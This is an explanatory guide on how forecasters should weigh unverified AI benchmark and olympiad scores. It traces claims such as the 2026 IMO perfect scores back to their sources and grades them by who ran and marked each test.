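# How forecasters should weigh unverified benchmark scores for AI systems

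## What counts as an unverified score and why forecasters use one

An AI system's score is unverified if no official marker, outside tester or proof-checking program has confirmed it, though it may well be correct. Some scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Others come from competition exams written for people, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for school students, whose problems researchers also give to AI systems. Scores on both are a large part of forecasters' evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Many are published before anyone outside the company that built the system has checked them, so forecasters have to decide how much weight to give them in the meantime.

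On 30 September 2026, for instance, Google announced a model called Gemini 4 Argon and claimed a record 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long and complex software engineering tasks. InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) repeated the figure. Only a small group of testers could use the model, and according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*, Google would not say exactly when others could. Suppose a forecaster had to give a probability that same week that some model would pass 80% on DeepSWE before the end of the year. If Google's figure is right, the record is 2.1 points short of 80%, but the forecaster cannot run Argon to check.

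At least one outside company that tests and ranks models had already run Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts the model at 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That result makes it more credible that Argon is among the leading models, though it does not confirm the 77.9% score on DeepSWE. But a forecaster who discards the DeepSWE score has to start from an older record, which is probably out of date.

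### From question to published number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, explains the steps of testing a model in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Its example is GPQA Diamond, one of the simplest benchmarks, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. The tester puts each question and its four possible answers into a prompt template, a standard text that instructs the model how to reply, and chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Software then sends the prompt to the model, usually over the internet to a company that hosts it. A program searches the model's reply for a letter and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct letters, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, testers usually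 run the whole set between 8 and 32 times and publish the average.

Harder benchmarks need more software to run them and different methods of marking. In a software engineering test, the model has to open files, run commands and change code, so the tester needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tasks, manages its tools and context, and scores its answers. Automatic tests can check code, a second AI model can grade free text against a marking guide, and human markers usually read the proofs in a mathematics contest.

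Grading rules alone can make a score very low. Epoch AI gives no points on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, and as a result one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

Test conditions are everything besides the model that affects a score: model version, prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and question subset. No common rule sets them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide for comment in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A published percentage therefore reflects both the model and the test conditions, but readers often see only the percentage.

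### Who reports a score

Google's 77.9% is a developer-reported score, meaning that the organisation behind the system published it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that company announcements have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers in defining the state of the art. They collected 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements. Of those benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so for most of them a forecaster will find no score announced by a rival to compare.

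Developers also stand to gain from high scores. The Leiden Declaration, backed by more than 150 professors, warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI systems' mathematical abilities and pointed to developers' commercial incentive (Jamaica Observer, 2026). That incentive is a reason to examine a score closely, but it is hardly evidence that the score is wrong.

An informal test is one run by an individual or group outside the developer, without an agreed protocol or independent checking. For example, someone might paste this year's olympiad problems into a chatbot, mark the answers and post the total. Lawrence Chan's 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* recommends something similar to ordinary users, which is to keep a set of problems that current models cannot help with and try it on each new release. This is good advice for a person choosing a tool, but the results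 are less informative to other people, who do not know what the tester asked or how generously they marked the answers.

A secondhand report is a score repeated by someone who neither ran nor graded the test. InfoCom's article is one, and so is Digital Trends' account of Argon's wins over its rivals, which uses figures Google released. More articles repeating the same figures would not add new measurements.

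### What verification confirms

A score counts as verified after official marking, an independent run or a machine-checked proof. These confirm different things, so it matters to a forecaster which one a score has had.

Official marking, done by the body that runs the competition under its own marking scheme, confirms that the developer's submitted answers deserve the marks claimed. It does not confirm the conditions in which the system produced them. In 2025 technology companies privately tested their models on the problems that 641 students from 112 countries had faced at the IMO, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* (2025). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers "cannot validate the methods". Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that he meant the amount of computing, any human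 involvement, and whether the results could be reproduced. Nobody from the IMO watched the models work, as supervisors watch the students in the exam hall.

In an independent run, someone other than the developer carries out the test under a published protocol. This covers the test conditions, because the tester sets them. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its task code and, for most of its own benchmarks, a log of every exchange with the model. It is confident that its results are accurate for the settings it used, but says they may still be inflated by contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A NIST programme launched in July 2026 tries to prevent this by testing models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

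An independent result also applies only to the version tested. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a series of puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and later called the public o3 "a different model". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reported that every released tier used less compute than the version the foundation had tested.

Even an independent score can be influenced by the developer's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check on a few trial questions that their results are broadly consistent with developer-reported or other published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up, but evaluators who look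 for errors mainly when their results disagree with the developer's will agree with the developer somewhat more often than if the two measurements were separate.

For a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI system writes the argument in a formal language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, so a marker's leniency can't affect the result. Someone must still judge whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. The proof also confirms only that one problem was solved, not how many others the system failed. No proof, machine-checked or not, shows who did the work. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, the European Mathematical Society noted in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper acknowledges a joint effort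 of mathematicians and AI models.

### Three questions about a score

People who disagree about a score often disagree about different things. They may doubt that the system obtained the number. They may accept the number but doubt that it measures what it is supposed to measure (its construct validity). Or they may accept both but doubt that it shows a general ability that would appear on other tasks and outside the test. Verification mostly addresses the first doubt.

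Unizen AI, a small Swedish company, provided an unusually clear example of an unverified score in November 2026, when it announced 79.86 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields. The benchmark's designers built it to test the research capabilities that they say artificial superintelligence requires. The company kept a tamper-evident record of every score, reported that separate re-runs gave the same results, and stated that the score was local and non-official. This is more evidence that the system obtained the score than most announcements offer, although all of it comes from the company.

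The label is misleading because Unizen's engine uses no language model while solving the tasks. It uses mathematical models that the company built and tuned separately for each task. ASI-Bench varies how much guidance the solver receives, from a full description of the method to only the objective and the data. Across the 18 AI configurations in the benchmark's own paper, the average score falls by 24.29 points from the most guidance to the least. Unizen's score changes by only 0.04 points because its engine does not read the guidance. With the least guidance, it scores 79.92, against 51.60 for the best published AI system. The result supports only the claim that people who can see the tasks can build good solutions to them. It does not show that a laptop program costing 20 cents a run outdoes the leading AI models at research, as a reader who trusted the label would conclude.

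Large developers' announcements tend to go wrong in a milder way. Chan's judgement was that specific claims about benchmark performance "are almost always correct" while headline claims often mislead. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus in 2024 compared the model with GPT-4 and showed it ahead. The GPT-4 figures dated from March 2023, however, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results. (Chan, who had used all of these models, still thought Opus slightly the better one.)

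General ability comes in degrees. The smallest step beyond a benchmark is to more questions of the same kind. NIST calls a model's expected score on these its generalized accuracy, and has tried a statistical method for estimating it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. Going from contest problems to research is a much larger step. Scientific American observed of the 2025 olympiad results that exam questions are not comparable to the problems professional mathematicians work on. That was a fair point about what the exam could establish, but it did not imply that AI systems would fail at research. Evidence on research had to come from research problems, and the Navier–Stokes announcement had provided some by September 2026.

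### What forecasters do with a score

Forecasters use benchmark scores in three ways, and the same doubt about a score can matter a great deal for one use and very little for another.

A forecaster can use a score as today's starting level. For the DeepSWE question, the forecaster measures the gap between the 77.9% record and 80%, then estimates how likely the field is to close it in three months. Any error in the starting level makes the gap wrong by the same amount. If Argon would score 73% under the question's required conditions, the gap is 7 points instead of about 2.

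Forecasters can also use a score as a point on a trend. Epoch AI fits a single capability index to many benchmarks. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 of them, some from its own runs and some from outside leaderboards, with index values for 264 models. How precisely a score measures capability depends on where it falls in the benchmark's range. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model in which the score follows an S-shaped curve f as capability c rises. If scores typically scatter around the curve by an amount σ, the uncertainty in capability is about σ / f′(c), the scatter divided by the slope. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, gives an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75. A score of 95% gives 176 ± 4, because the curve is nearly flat there. The post warns readers not to take these particular curves too seriously,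 but the reasoning holds for any test with a ceiling. The newest score is at the end of the trend line, where it affects the slope most, and outsiders have had the least time to check it.

Finally, a score can settle a forecasting question. The forecaster then has to predict what the resolution source (the publication or body whose statement decides the outcome) will publish. The rules of the DeepSWE question determine whether a developer's announcement of 80.1% is enough to settle it or an independent run is required, regardless of whether the announced score is accurate.

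Even a verified score can leave such a question in dispute. The ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 at 62.7% with its own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A question about passing 90% could therefore resolve either way depending on the harness, a detail its author may not have thought of. Rankings can also change when an index is revised. Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place in October 2026 and lost that place about a week later when the index changed, according to Pearl (2026), *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*. GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting scored 53 on the index in September and, judging by the margins in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), scores 57 on the new version.

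### The cost of waiting

Forecasters cannot always wait for a score to be verified, because outsiders cannot test some models. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model better than Claude Mythos 5, its best public one, and that nobody outside could try it. Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks only on models it can access, so it has no results for models that stay inside a company. This gap in coverage may widen. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports, secondhand from Axios, that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones, and that one option under discussion is to offer restricted applications instead of a full public release. Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. If the account is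 right, forecasters who count only verified scores will consistently underestimate how capable the best models are.

Even when a model is released, outside checks take time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do some of their testing only after release, and that the wider community mostly cites other numbers. Outside scores from the first days after a release may also be too low for reasons unrelated to the model. Epoch AI found that hosting companies serve new models noticeably worse than established ones, with cut-off replies and failed requests that can count as wrong answers.

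Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Cards* that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. This leaves only about 900 pairs for which a forecaster can compare reports from different parties. The single party is often an outside tester, so the figure does not mean that nearly all scores are developers' own claims.

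## Tracing a report back to the people who ran the test

Someone who reads in the news that an AI system scored 42 out of 42 on an olympiad is usually several steps away from anyone who saw the system work. Tracing the report means going back along those steps:

1. Find the earliest statement of the number and who made it.
2. Establish who ran the system, who marked its answers and who is only repeating the result.
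3. Recover the exact model, the set of questions and the test conditions.
4. Count the separate tests behind the reports, not the articles about them.

The IMO of July 2026 is a useful case to practise on. It had six problems worth seven points each, and 29 points earned a gold medal. Seven of the 666 students scored the full 42. Within days, two Chinese companies announced that their AI systems had also scored 42, and an American investor published perfect scores for several more. News coverage often failed to distinguish between these results.

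### Finding the first statement

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia, and that Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, announced one for its model dots-note-3.0. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he had given the problems to four other models himself and all four had scored 42.

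The same story soon appeared in other languages. HotNews' *Premieră* (2026), in Romanian, credits AFP. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), in Ukrainian, credits two other websites for text that matches AFP's almost sentence for sentence. KultureGeek's *Des IA décrochent un score parfait à un célèbre concours de mathématiques* (2026), in French, names no agency but has the same figures and the same remark by Das. When an article gives no credit, shared quotations are the best clue to its source, because two reporters who had interviewed Das separately would probably have quoted different sentences.

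AFP's sources were a statement by Xiaohongshu, an announcement by Huawei on 22 July and a LinkedIn post by Das, so a forecaster should read those next. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, cites another source, a post on the model's website, but it leads back to Xiaohongshu and so adds no second measurement.

Details change as outlets retell a story. An AI-generated summary above the Straits Times article places the results at the 2024 olympiad and claims that experts confirm AI's rapid progress, though the only outside commentator in the article is Das, an investor. AFP attributes to Xiaohongshu the statement that the test prohibited human intervention, but KultureGeek's French article says the organisers imposed this condition to make the result credible. KultureGeek thus presents a company's description of its own test as a rule enforced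 by a neutral body, and someone who read only that article would trust the score more than the evidence allows.

### Who ran the systems and who marked them

Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. AFP quotes Huawei only on Celia's "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities", not on who marked its answers. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, reported that the organisers had marked both companies' entries, but attributed this to unnamed analysts. None of these articles quotes the IMO on any AI system's score. They cite its official scoreboard only for the students' results.

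A third company, NVIDIA, provides better evidence that the organisers marked AI entries at all. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA entered a system built on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The system received the organisers' problem statements and had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, and official IMO graders marked its proofs. It scored 30, because the graders gave it only a single point for Problem 3 and another for Problem 6, but full marks for the other four. NVIDIA's two checks by AI models had both put the total at about 32, and the company published the lower official score along with the proofs. This account makes Xiaohongshu's more plausible, since both describe problems supplied by the organisers, a time limit and official grading, but it does not confirm that dots-note-3.0 scored 42.

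Readers also had to ask who did the marking a year earlier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's 35 points had official certification, while former medallists marked OpenAI's.

Das's results are harder to establish because press accounts conflict. AFP and KultureGeek report that he tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and a system from the start-up Axiom Math, and that all four got perfect scores. In another press account, he tested seven models and three scored a perfect 42, with the result from Axiom's system, AxiomProver, treated as separate. The difference matters to a forecaster because perfect scores from all four models would suggest that almost any leading model can now do this, while three out of seven would suggest that it depends on the model.

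Jurnalul adds that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers of all four systems. If so, a Claude-based marker judged a Claude model's work. The claim is also doubtful for AxiomProver, because a program can check its formal proofs without any marker. Further news coverage will not settle these points, but Das's own post and repository are the places to look for the full list of models he tried, the number of attempts each one had and the instructions he gave the markers.

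### Recovering the model and the conditions

Other groups ran some of the same models on the same six problems and got different totals. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) covers eight models that the company ran in its own coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41, close to Das's figures, but Kimi K3 scored 35. Two AI models marked each proof without being told which system had written it, and a third resolved disagreements.

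The 35 is, if anything, too high, because Cline gave each model several attempts and kept the best score on each problem, so a total may combine answers from different runs. The headline price of 12 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30 points covers only its single best run and leaves out the cost of the other attempts. Cline states both facts, but someone who repeats "gold for 12 cents" omits them.

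The software around the model can matter more than the number of attempts. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of the AutoFyn agent system, compares AutoFyn with each AI company's own coding agent. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its own company's agent, below the gold cutoff, and 32.0 under AutoFyn, above it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points under AutoFyn, so its average in OpenAI's agent was at most 40. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems in both agents. Each run was audited by a different AI model from the one that wrote the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

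In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), Kimi K3 solved all six problems using a workflow that spreads the work over several sessions. Reports on Kimi K3 therefore include scores of 42, 35 and six out of six. A forecaster who finds only one of them should record it as a score for Kimi K3 in a particular set-up. Forecasters should treat time limits the same way. NVIDIA let its system continue after the contest deadline, and after more than eight hours it found a better answer to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave that answer 4 points, which would raise the total from the official 30 to 33.

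Anthropic gives most of what a forecaster needs to know about its own test of Claude Opus 5. The model wrote four solutions to each problem without tools, at its highest effort setting and within a limit of 256,000 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). It ran out of space on one of the 24 solutions and had to try again at lower effort. Three AI models marked the solutions against rubrics that another model had written and Anthropic had checked. A solution passed only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 points. The only gap in this record is that Anthropic arranged every stage, including the choice of experts.

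### What a Lean proof settles

Axiom Math published AxiomProver's solutions in Lean, a formal language for machine-checked proofs. Tatanov (2025), a newcomer asking on the Lean community's forum how an IMO challenge would work, described the usual format. The problem is a Lean file containing a theorem, with the word "sorry" wherever the solver must supply something. The solver replaces each "sorry" without changing the rest of the file. If Lean's compiler then accepts every expression, the theorem is proved.

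Anyone can download the proof files and rerun the Lean check, so it doesn't matter whether Axiom is honest. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, whereas a human marker can give 3 points for a promising start. AxiomProver's "42 out of 42" is six accepted proofs converted into IMO points, at seven points each.

The formal statement still has to match the problem the students faced, and a small slip in translating the English text into Lean can make the task much easier. For example, if the translated conditions contradict one another, nothing satisfies them, and Lean will accept a trivial proof of any claim about the objects they describe. Even the English wording can be uncertain for older contests. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* took many of its problem texts from copies of the official ones and warns that these frequently contradict each other.

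Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof have another weakness. If a problem asks for all whole numbers with some property, a solver could answer "the set of all whole numbers with that property" and prove it correct in one line. Lean would accept the proof, so a person has to judge whether the answer does more than restate the problem.

Several groups therefore add a separate check. For Lean's public leaderboard of AI provers, new problem statements are reviewed before they enter the benchmark, and a program verifies the solutions. The system in *Magenta* (2026) first writes an informal solution and then a Lean version of it. For the 2026 IMO problems, its developers added a final judge that compares the Lean code with the original problem and the informal argument. They count a solution as complete only if it passes both Lean and this judge. The judge guards against a mistranslated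 problem, but the result then depends again on a judgement that can be wrong.

A proof file also doesn't reliably show how long the work took. Axiom (2026) announced that AxiomProver had solved all 12 problems, 8 of them within the exam time, on the December 2025 Putnam, an American university competition. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the repository that holds the proofs, marks the late solutions with an asterisk and lists the minutes and tokens that individual problems took. Without those notes, a reader who compiled all 12 proofs could not reliably tell which were late. For the IMO, a forecaster should look for the same notes and for a statement of what people did during the run, such as translating the problems, restarting the system or choosing between its attempts.

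### Counting origins instead of articles

At least six news articles in English, Romanian, Ukrainian and French gave dots-note-3.0's score. All of them trace back to Xiaohongshu, so they count as one report. Das's results also count as one report, however many outlets carried them.

The evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger, because Das, Cline, the AutoFyn team and *Humanize Olympiad Agents* each ran the model themselves. Their results agree that it can solve nearly everything on the test, and AutoFyn's comparison shows that it does not score 42 every time. The four runs are separate, but two depend on other people's work. Cline gave its AI markers Lean solutions to compare with the proofs, and *Humanize Olympiad Agents* takes its Lean versions of the six problems from Axiom. If Axiom mistranslated a problem, the mistake would affect both AxiomProver's result and the one in *Humanize Olympiad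 Agents*, so their agreement would not reveal it.

Technical papers also repeat one another's scores, so a score in a paper may be secondhand. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed a random sample of 40 reports that accompanied open-weight models (models anyone can download). In 22 of them, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other reports. Only 8 gave scores from rerunning the rivals under one set-up, including Xiaohongshu's report on an earlier model, dots1. Language models classified the reports and no person has yet checked their work, though the two main models agreed on whether scores were copied in 82% of the reports. The counts are probably close but could easily be off by one or two.

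Copying scores is often unavoidable, since a company may be unable to run a rival's model, and it does little harm when the table notes explain it. Anthropic says the rival scores in its main comparison table come from the other developers' publications or from leaderboards. For FrontierBench, a software benchmark, the table uses an outside group's results, which put Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.9 points. Anthropic also ran both models itself in a single harness and found a lead of 6.9 points. If three later papers copy the 8.9-point comparison, a reader who does not check the notes may think four groups measured it.

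### Grading what the trace finds

Intelligence analysts have long had to grade reports they cannot check, and many use the Admiralty code. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the particular statement, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. The ratings are separate because any source, good or poor, can be right about one thing and wrong about another. Jurnalul's article, for example, wrongly dates Google's 2024 silver-medal result to "last year", but it was also the article that warned readers not to treat Das's private test as equal to official marking.

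In the original code, the letter depends largely on the source's record. Few AI developers have a long record of olympiad scores that outsiders have checked, so in the version below the letter depends on how close the source was to the test and how much the source disclosed.

| Letter: the source | Number: the score |
|---|---|
| A: The official marker, or an independent tester with a published protocol, reports the score | 1: Official marking, an independent run or a machine-checked proof confirms the score, and outsiders can see the confirmation |
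| B: The people who ran the system report it and describe the conditions and the marking | 2: Outsiders can check the answers, or a separate test of the same model roughly agrees |
| C: The people who ran the system report it but leave out important details | 3: Nothing outside the source's own account supports or contradicts it |
| D: The trail ends in secondhand reports that are unclear or disagree about who ran or marked the test | 4: A separate test of the same model gave a clearly different score, and nobody has explained why |

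The next table shows grades on this scale for the main reports from 2026, based on the evidence above. The companies' original statements could change some of these grades.

| System and score | Who ran it | Who marked it | What outsiders can check | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0, 42 | Xiaohongshu | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu | The company's statement | C3 |
| Celia, 42 | Huawei | IMO organisers, according to unnamed analysts | The company's announcement | D3 |
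| Nemotron system, 30 | NVIDIA | IMO graders, according to NVIDIA | Proofs, code and models | B2 |
| AxiomProver, six proofs | Axiom Math | The Lean compiler | Proofs, by running Lean again | C1 |
| Claude Fable 5, 42 | Das | Claude-based agents, according to Jurnalul | Das's post and repository | D1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 | Das | The same | The same | D2 |
| Kimi K3, 42 | Das | The same | The same | D4 |
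| Kimi K3, 35 | Cline | Three AI models | Full records of the solutions | B4 |
| Claude Fable 5, all six problems | AutoFyn's developers | AI auditors, with review by three medallists | Archived proofs and audits | A1 |
| Claude Opus 5, 42 | Anthropic | Three AI models and human experts | The published method | B3 |

Das's test gets the same letter for all three models, lowered because accounts of how he ran it conflict. Each model gets a different number because other evidence supports the scores to different degrees, which a single rating would have hidden. AutoFyn's developers confirmed full marks for Claude Fable 5, other tests roughly support GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and Cline got a clearly lower score for Kimi K3.

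The grades describe evidence and are not probabilities. Claude Opus 5 has a grade of 3 because no one outside Anthropic has published a test of it on these problems, but its score of 42 is very likely close to right, given how well another Claude model did when outsiders ran it. Each grade also applies only to a specific claim about a result. AxiomProver's grade of 1 covers the claim that it proved six formal statements. The claim that it did so within exam time and without human help would get a 3 until Axiom's records support a different grade.

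The two Chinese entries, dots-note-3.0 and Celia, would each move to A1 if the IMO published a list of the AI systems it marked, with their scores, and both appeared on it with 42 points.

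## Who marks the answers in a competition exam

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. OpenAI hired its own markers, while the IMO's markers graded Google DeepMind's proofs. Whether the two scores deserve the same weight depends on how much room the exam leaves for markers to disagree.

### Final answers and written proofs

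Some exams leave the marker almost no room for judgment. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), each of the 15 answers is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can compare these answers with the key, so it hardly matters whether the developer or an outsider does the marking. If an AIME score is misleading, the cause is almost always something else, such as the number of attempts.

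The IMO, the Putnam and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) ask for written proofs. Markers must decide whether each step follows from the last, and whether a missing step is trivial or the whole difficulty of the problem. According to Epoch AI (2025), an IMO solution that finds the right final answer without proving it gets at most 1 point out of 7.

A model can therefore do well on one kind of exam and badly on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.7% on the AIME, according to *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025). On the 2025 IMO problems it averaged 13 points out of 42, or 31%, according to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). That result came from MathArena, a research project that tests models on newly released competition problems. IMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the marking explains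 only part of the gap.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) removed that complication in *The Open Proof Corpus* by comparing final answers and full proofs on the same problems. When the proof had to be right as well as the answer, the success rate fell by about 8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by nearly 30 for OpenAI's o3. The drop varies so much between models that a forecaster can't convert a final-answer score into a proof score with a fixed adjustment.

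### How the IMO awards its points

The IMO's markers are called coordinators. vEnhance (2025) describes the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, having been a coordinator at both contests. Before seeing any student's work, the coordinators for a problem solve it themselves and write a marking scheme that lists the points for each kind of partial progress. After the exam, they and the leader of each national team separately read that team's solutions. They then meet to agree on the scores, with the leader making the best honest case for the students and the coordinators trying to treat every country alike.

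Marking schemes can be much harsher than an outsider would guess. In one 2024 problem, a snail had to cross a grid of hidden monsters, and the solution had an easier and a harder case. The scheme listed 11 items, but only two mattered for almost all students, and these gave 1 point for the main idea in each case. Most solutions scored 0, 1 or 7. Someone marking without the scheme might well have given 3 or 4 points to a solution that fully solved the easier case.

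The IMO doesn't publish these marking schemes. On 28 June 2025, 17 days before that year's exam began, the coordinator Joseph Myers explained in an online discussion, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), that an AI system's score is comparable with students' scores only if it comes from the same scheme. Developers who wanted a comparable score therefore needed to arrange for coordinators to mark their proofs after the students', he said. Another participant had argued that Google's 2024 system, which scored 28 when gold required 29, morally deserved gold, because any student who solved four problems would have picked up a point somewhere on the other two. Myers disagreed because the most obvious ideas may earn no points on the hardest problems.

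### Two announcements of 35 points

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, within an hour of the students receiving their medals. An experimental model had solved Problems 1 to 5 and produced no solution to Problem 6. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researcher Alexander Wei said that OpenAI had hired former IMO medallists from outside the company. Three of them marked each proof and agreed unanimously that all five were correct.

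Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that it had also scored 35 points, for the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators had marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work, and quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. The Independent reported that the organisers recognised only Google DeepMind's result because OpenAI had not officially entered.

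Between the two announcements, Thang Luong, who led Google's entry, objected to OpenAI's claim in a post reported by Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025). He argued that the IMO has an official marking guideline that outsiders cannot see, so nobody can claim a medal without being marked against it, and that a single lost point would turn gold into silver. Luong worked for a competitor, but he was right that OpenAI's markers could not know what the guideline penalised. His argument is strongest for proofs with small gaps, because a complete and correct proof should get 7 points under any reasonable scheme.

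OpenAI's public reply mostly addressed why it had not taken part officially and when it had announced its result. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) collects statements by Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a version of the contest using Lean, but OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and nobody offered it an ordinary-language option. He said an IMO board member later asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony to announce, and it did. Myers, who had spoken to the IMO's secretary general, reported a general feeling among the jury and coordinators that announcing so soon was rude. He did not think any of the 91 coordinators had marked OpenAI's proofs.

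OpenAI's best answer to questions about the marking was to publish the proofs. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had considered using ChatGPT to make them more readable but posted the originals for transparency. Publishing them did more for the claim's credibility than the panel's unanimous verdict, because anyone with the necessary mathematics could repeat the marking.

### What the IMO confirmed

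Dolinar's statement that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods covered every company that had privately tested a model, including those the IMO had invited. He added that correct proofs are valid whether students or AI models produce them. The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) presented the statement as a verdict on OpenAI, but Dolinar most likely wrote it before OpenAI announced its result. The full text, which a participant copied into Jiang's discussion, mentions an event "later this morning" on 19 July, and OpenAI's announcement came at about 6 p.m. local time.

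Google acknowledges the same limit in the closing note of its announcement, which says that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct but did not review Google's system or processes. Marcus goes further, writing that Google's model ran under the IMO's supervision.

Some of the people who marked the students' work objected even to the word "official". In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who helped with problem setting and grading, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that asking one or two coordinators for an opinion is very different from marking that everyone in charge of the contest has endorsed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Such marking skips the meetings in which coordinators compare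 notes and keep their marks consistent. The coordinator also pointed out that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem, while no formal rules governed the AI entries.

Neither account names the company with the laptops, so they don't show that Google's proofs were marked at a party. Their doubts also have to be weighed against a statement, attributed by name to the IMO's president, that gives the score. A forecaster can reasonably record Google's 35 as officially marked, with a note that nobody has published how closely the procedure matched the one for students.

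### What readers found in the proofs

Outside readers soon compared the two sets of proofs. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who once placed sixth in the US olympiad, and Gary Marcus judged all ten correct but thought three of OpenAI's were much worse written than Google's. For Problem 2, a geometry problem, Google's system gave the kind of classical argument its setters probably had in mind, while OpenAI's turned the figure into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra.

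Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) says both systems solved the five problems "without a single logical gap". OpenAI's proof for Problem 3 follows nearly the same route as a human reference solution and is written in oddly clipped language. A reader who replied to the coordinator's post had checked Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected both companies to get full marks on all three.

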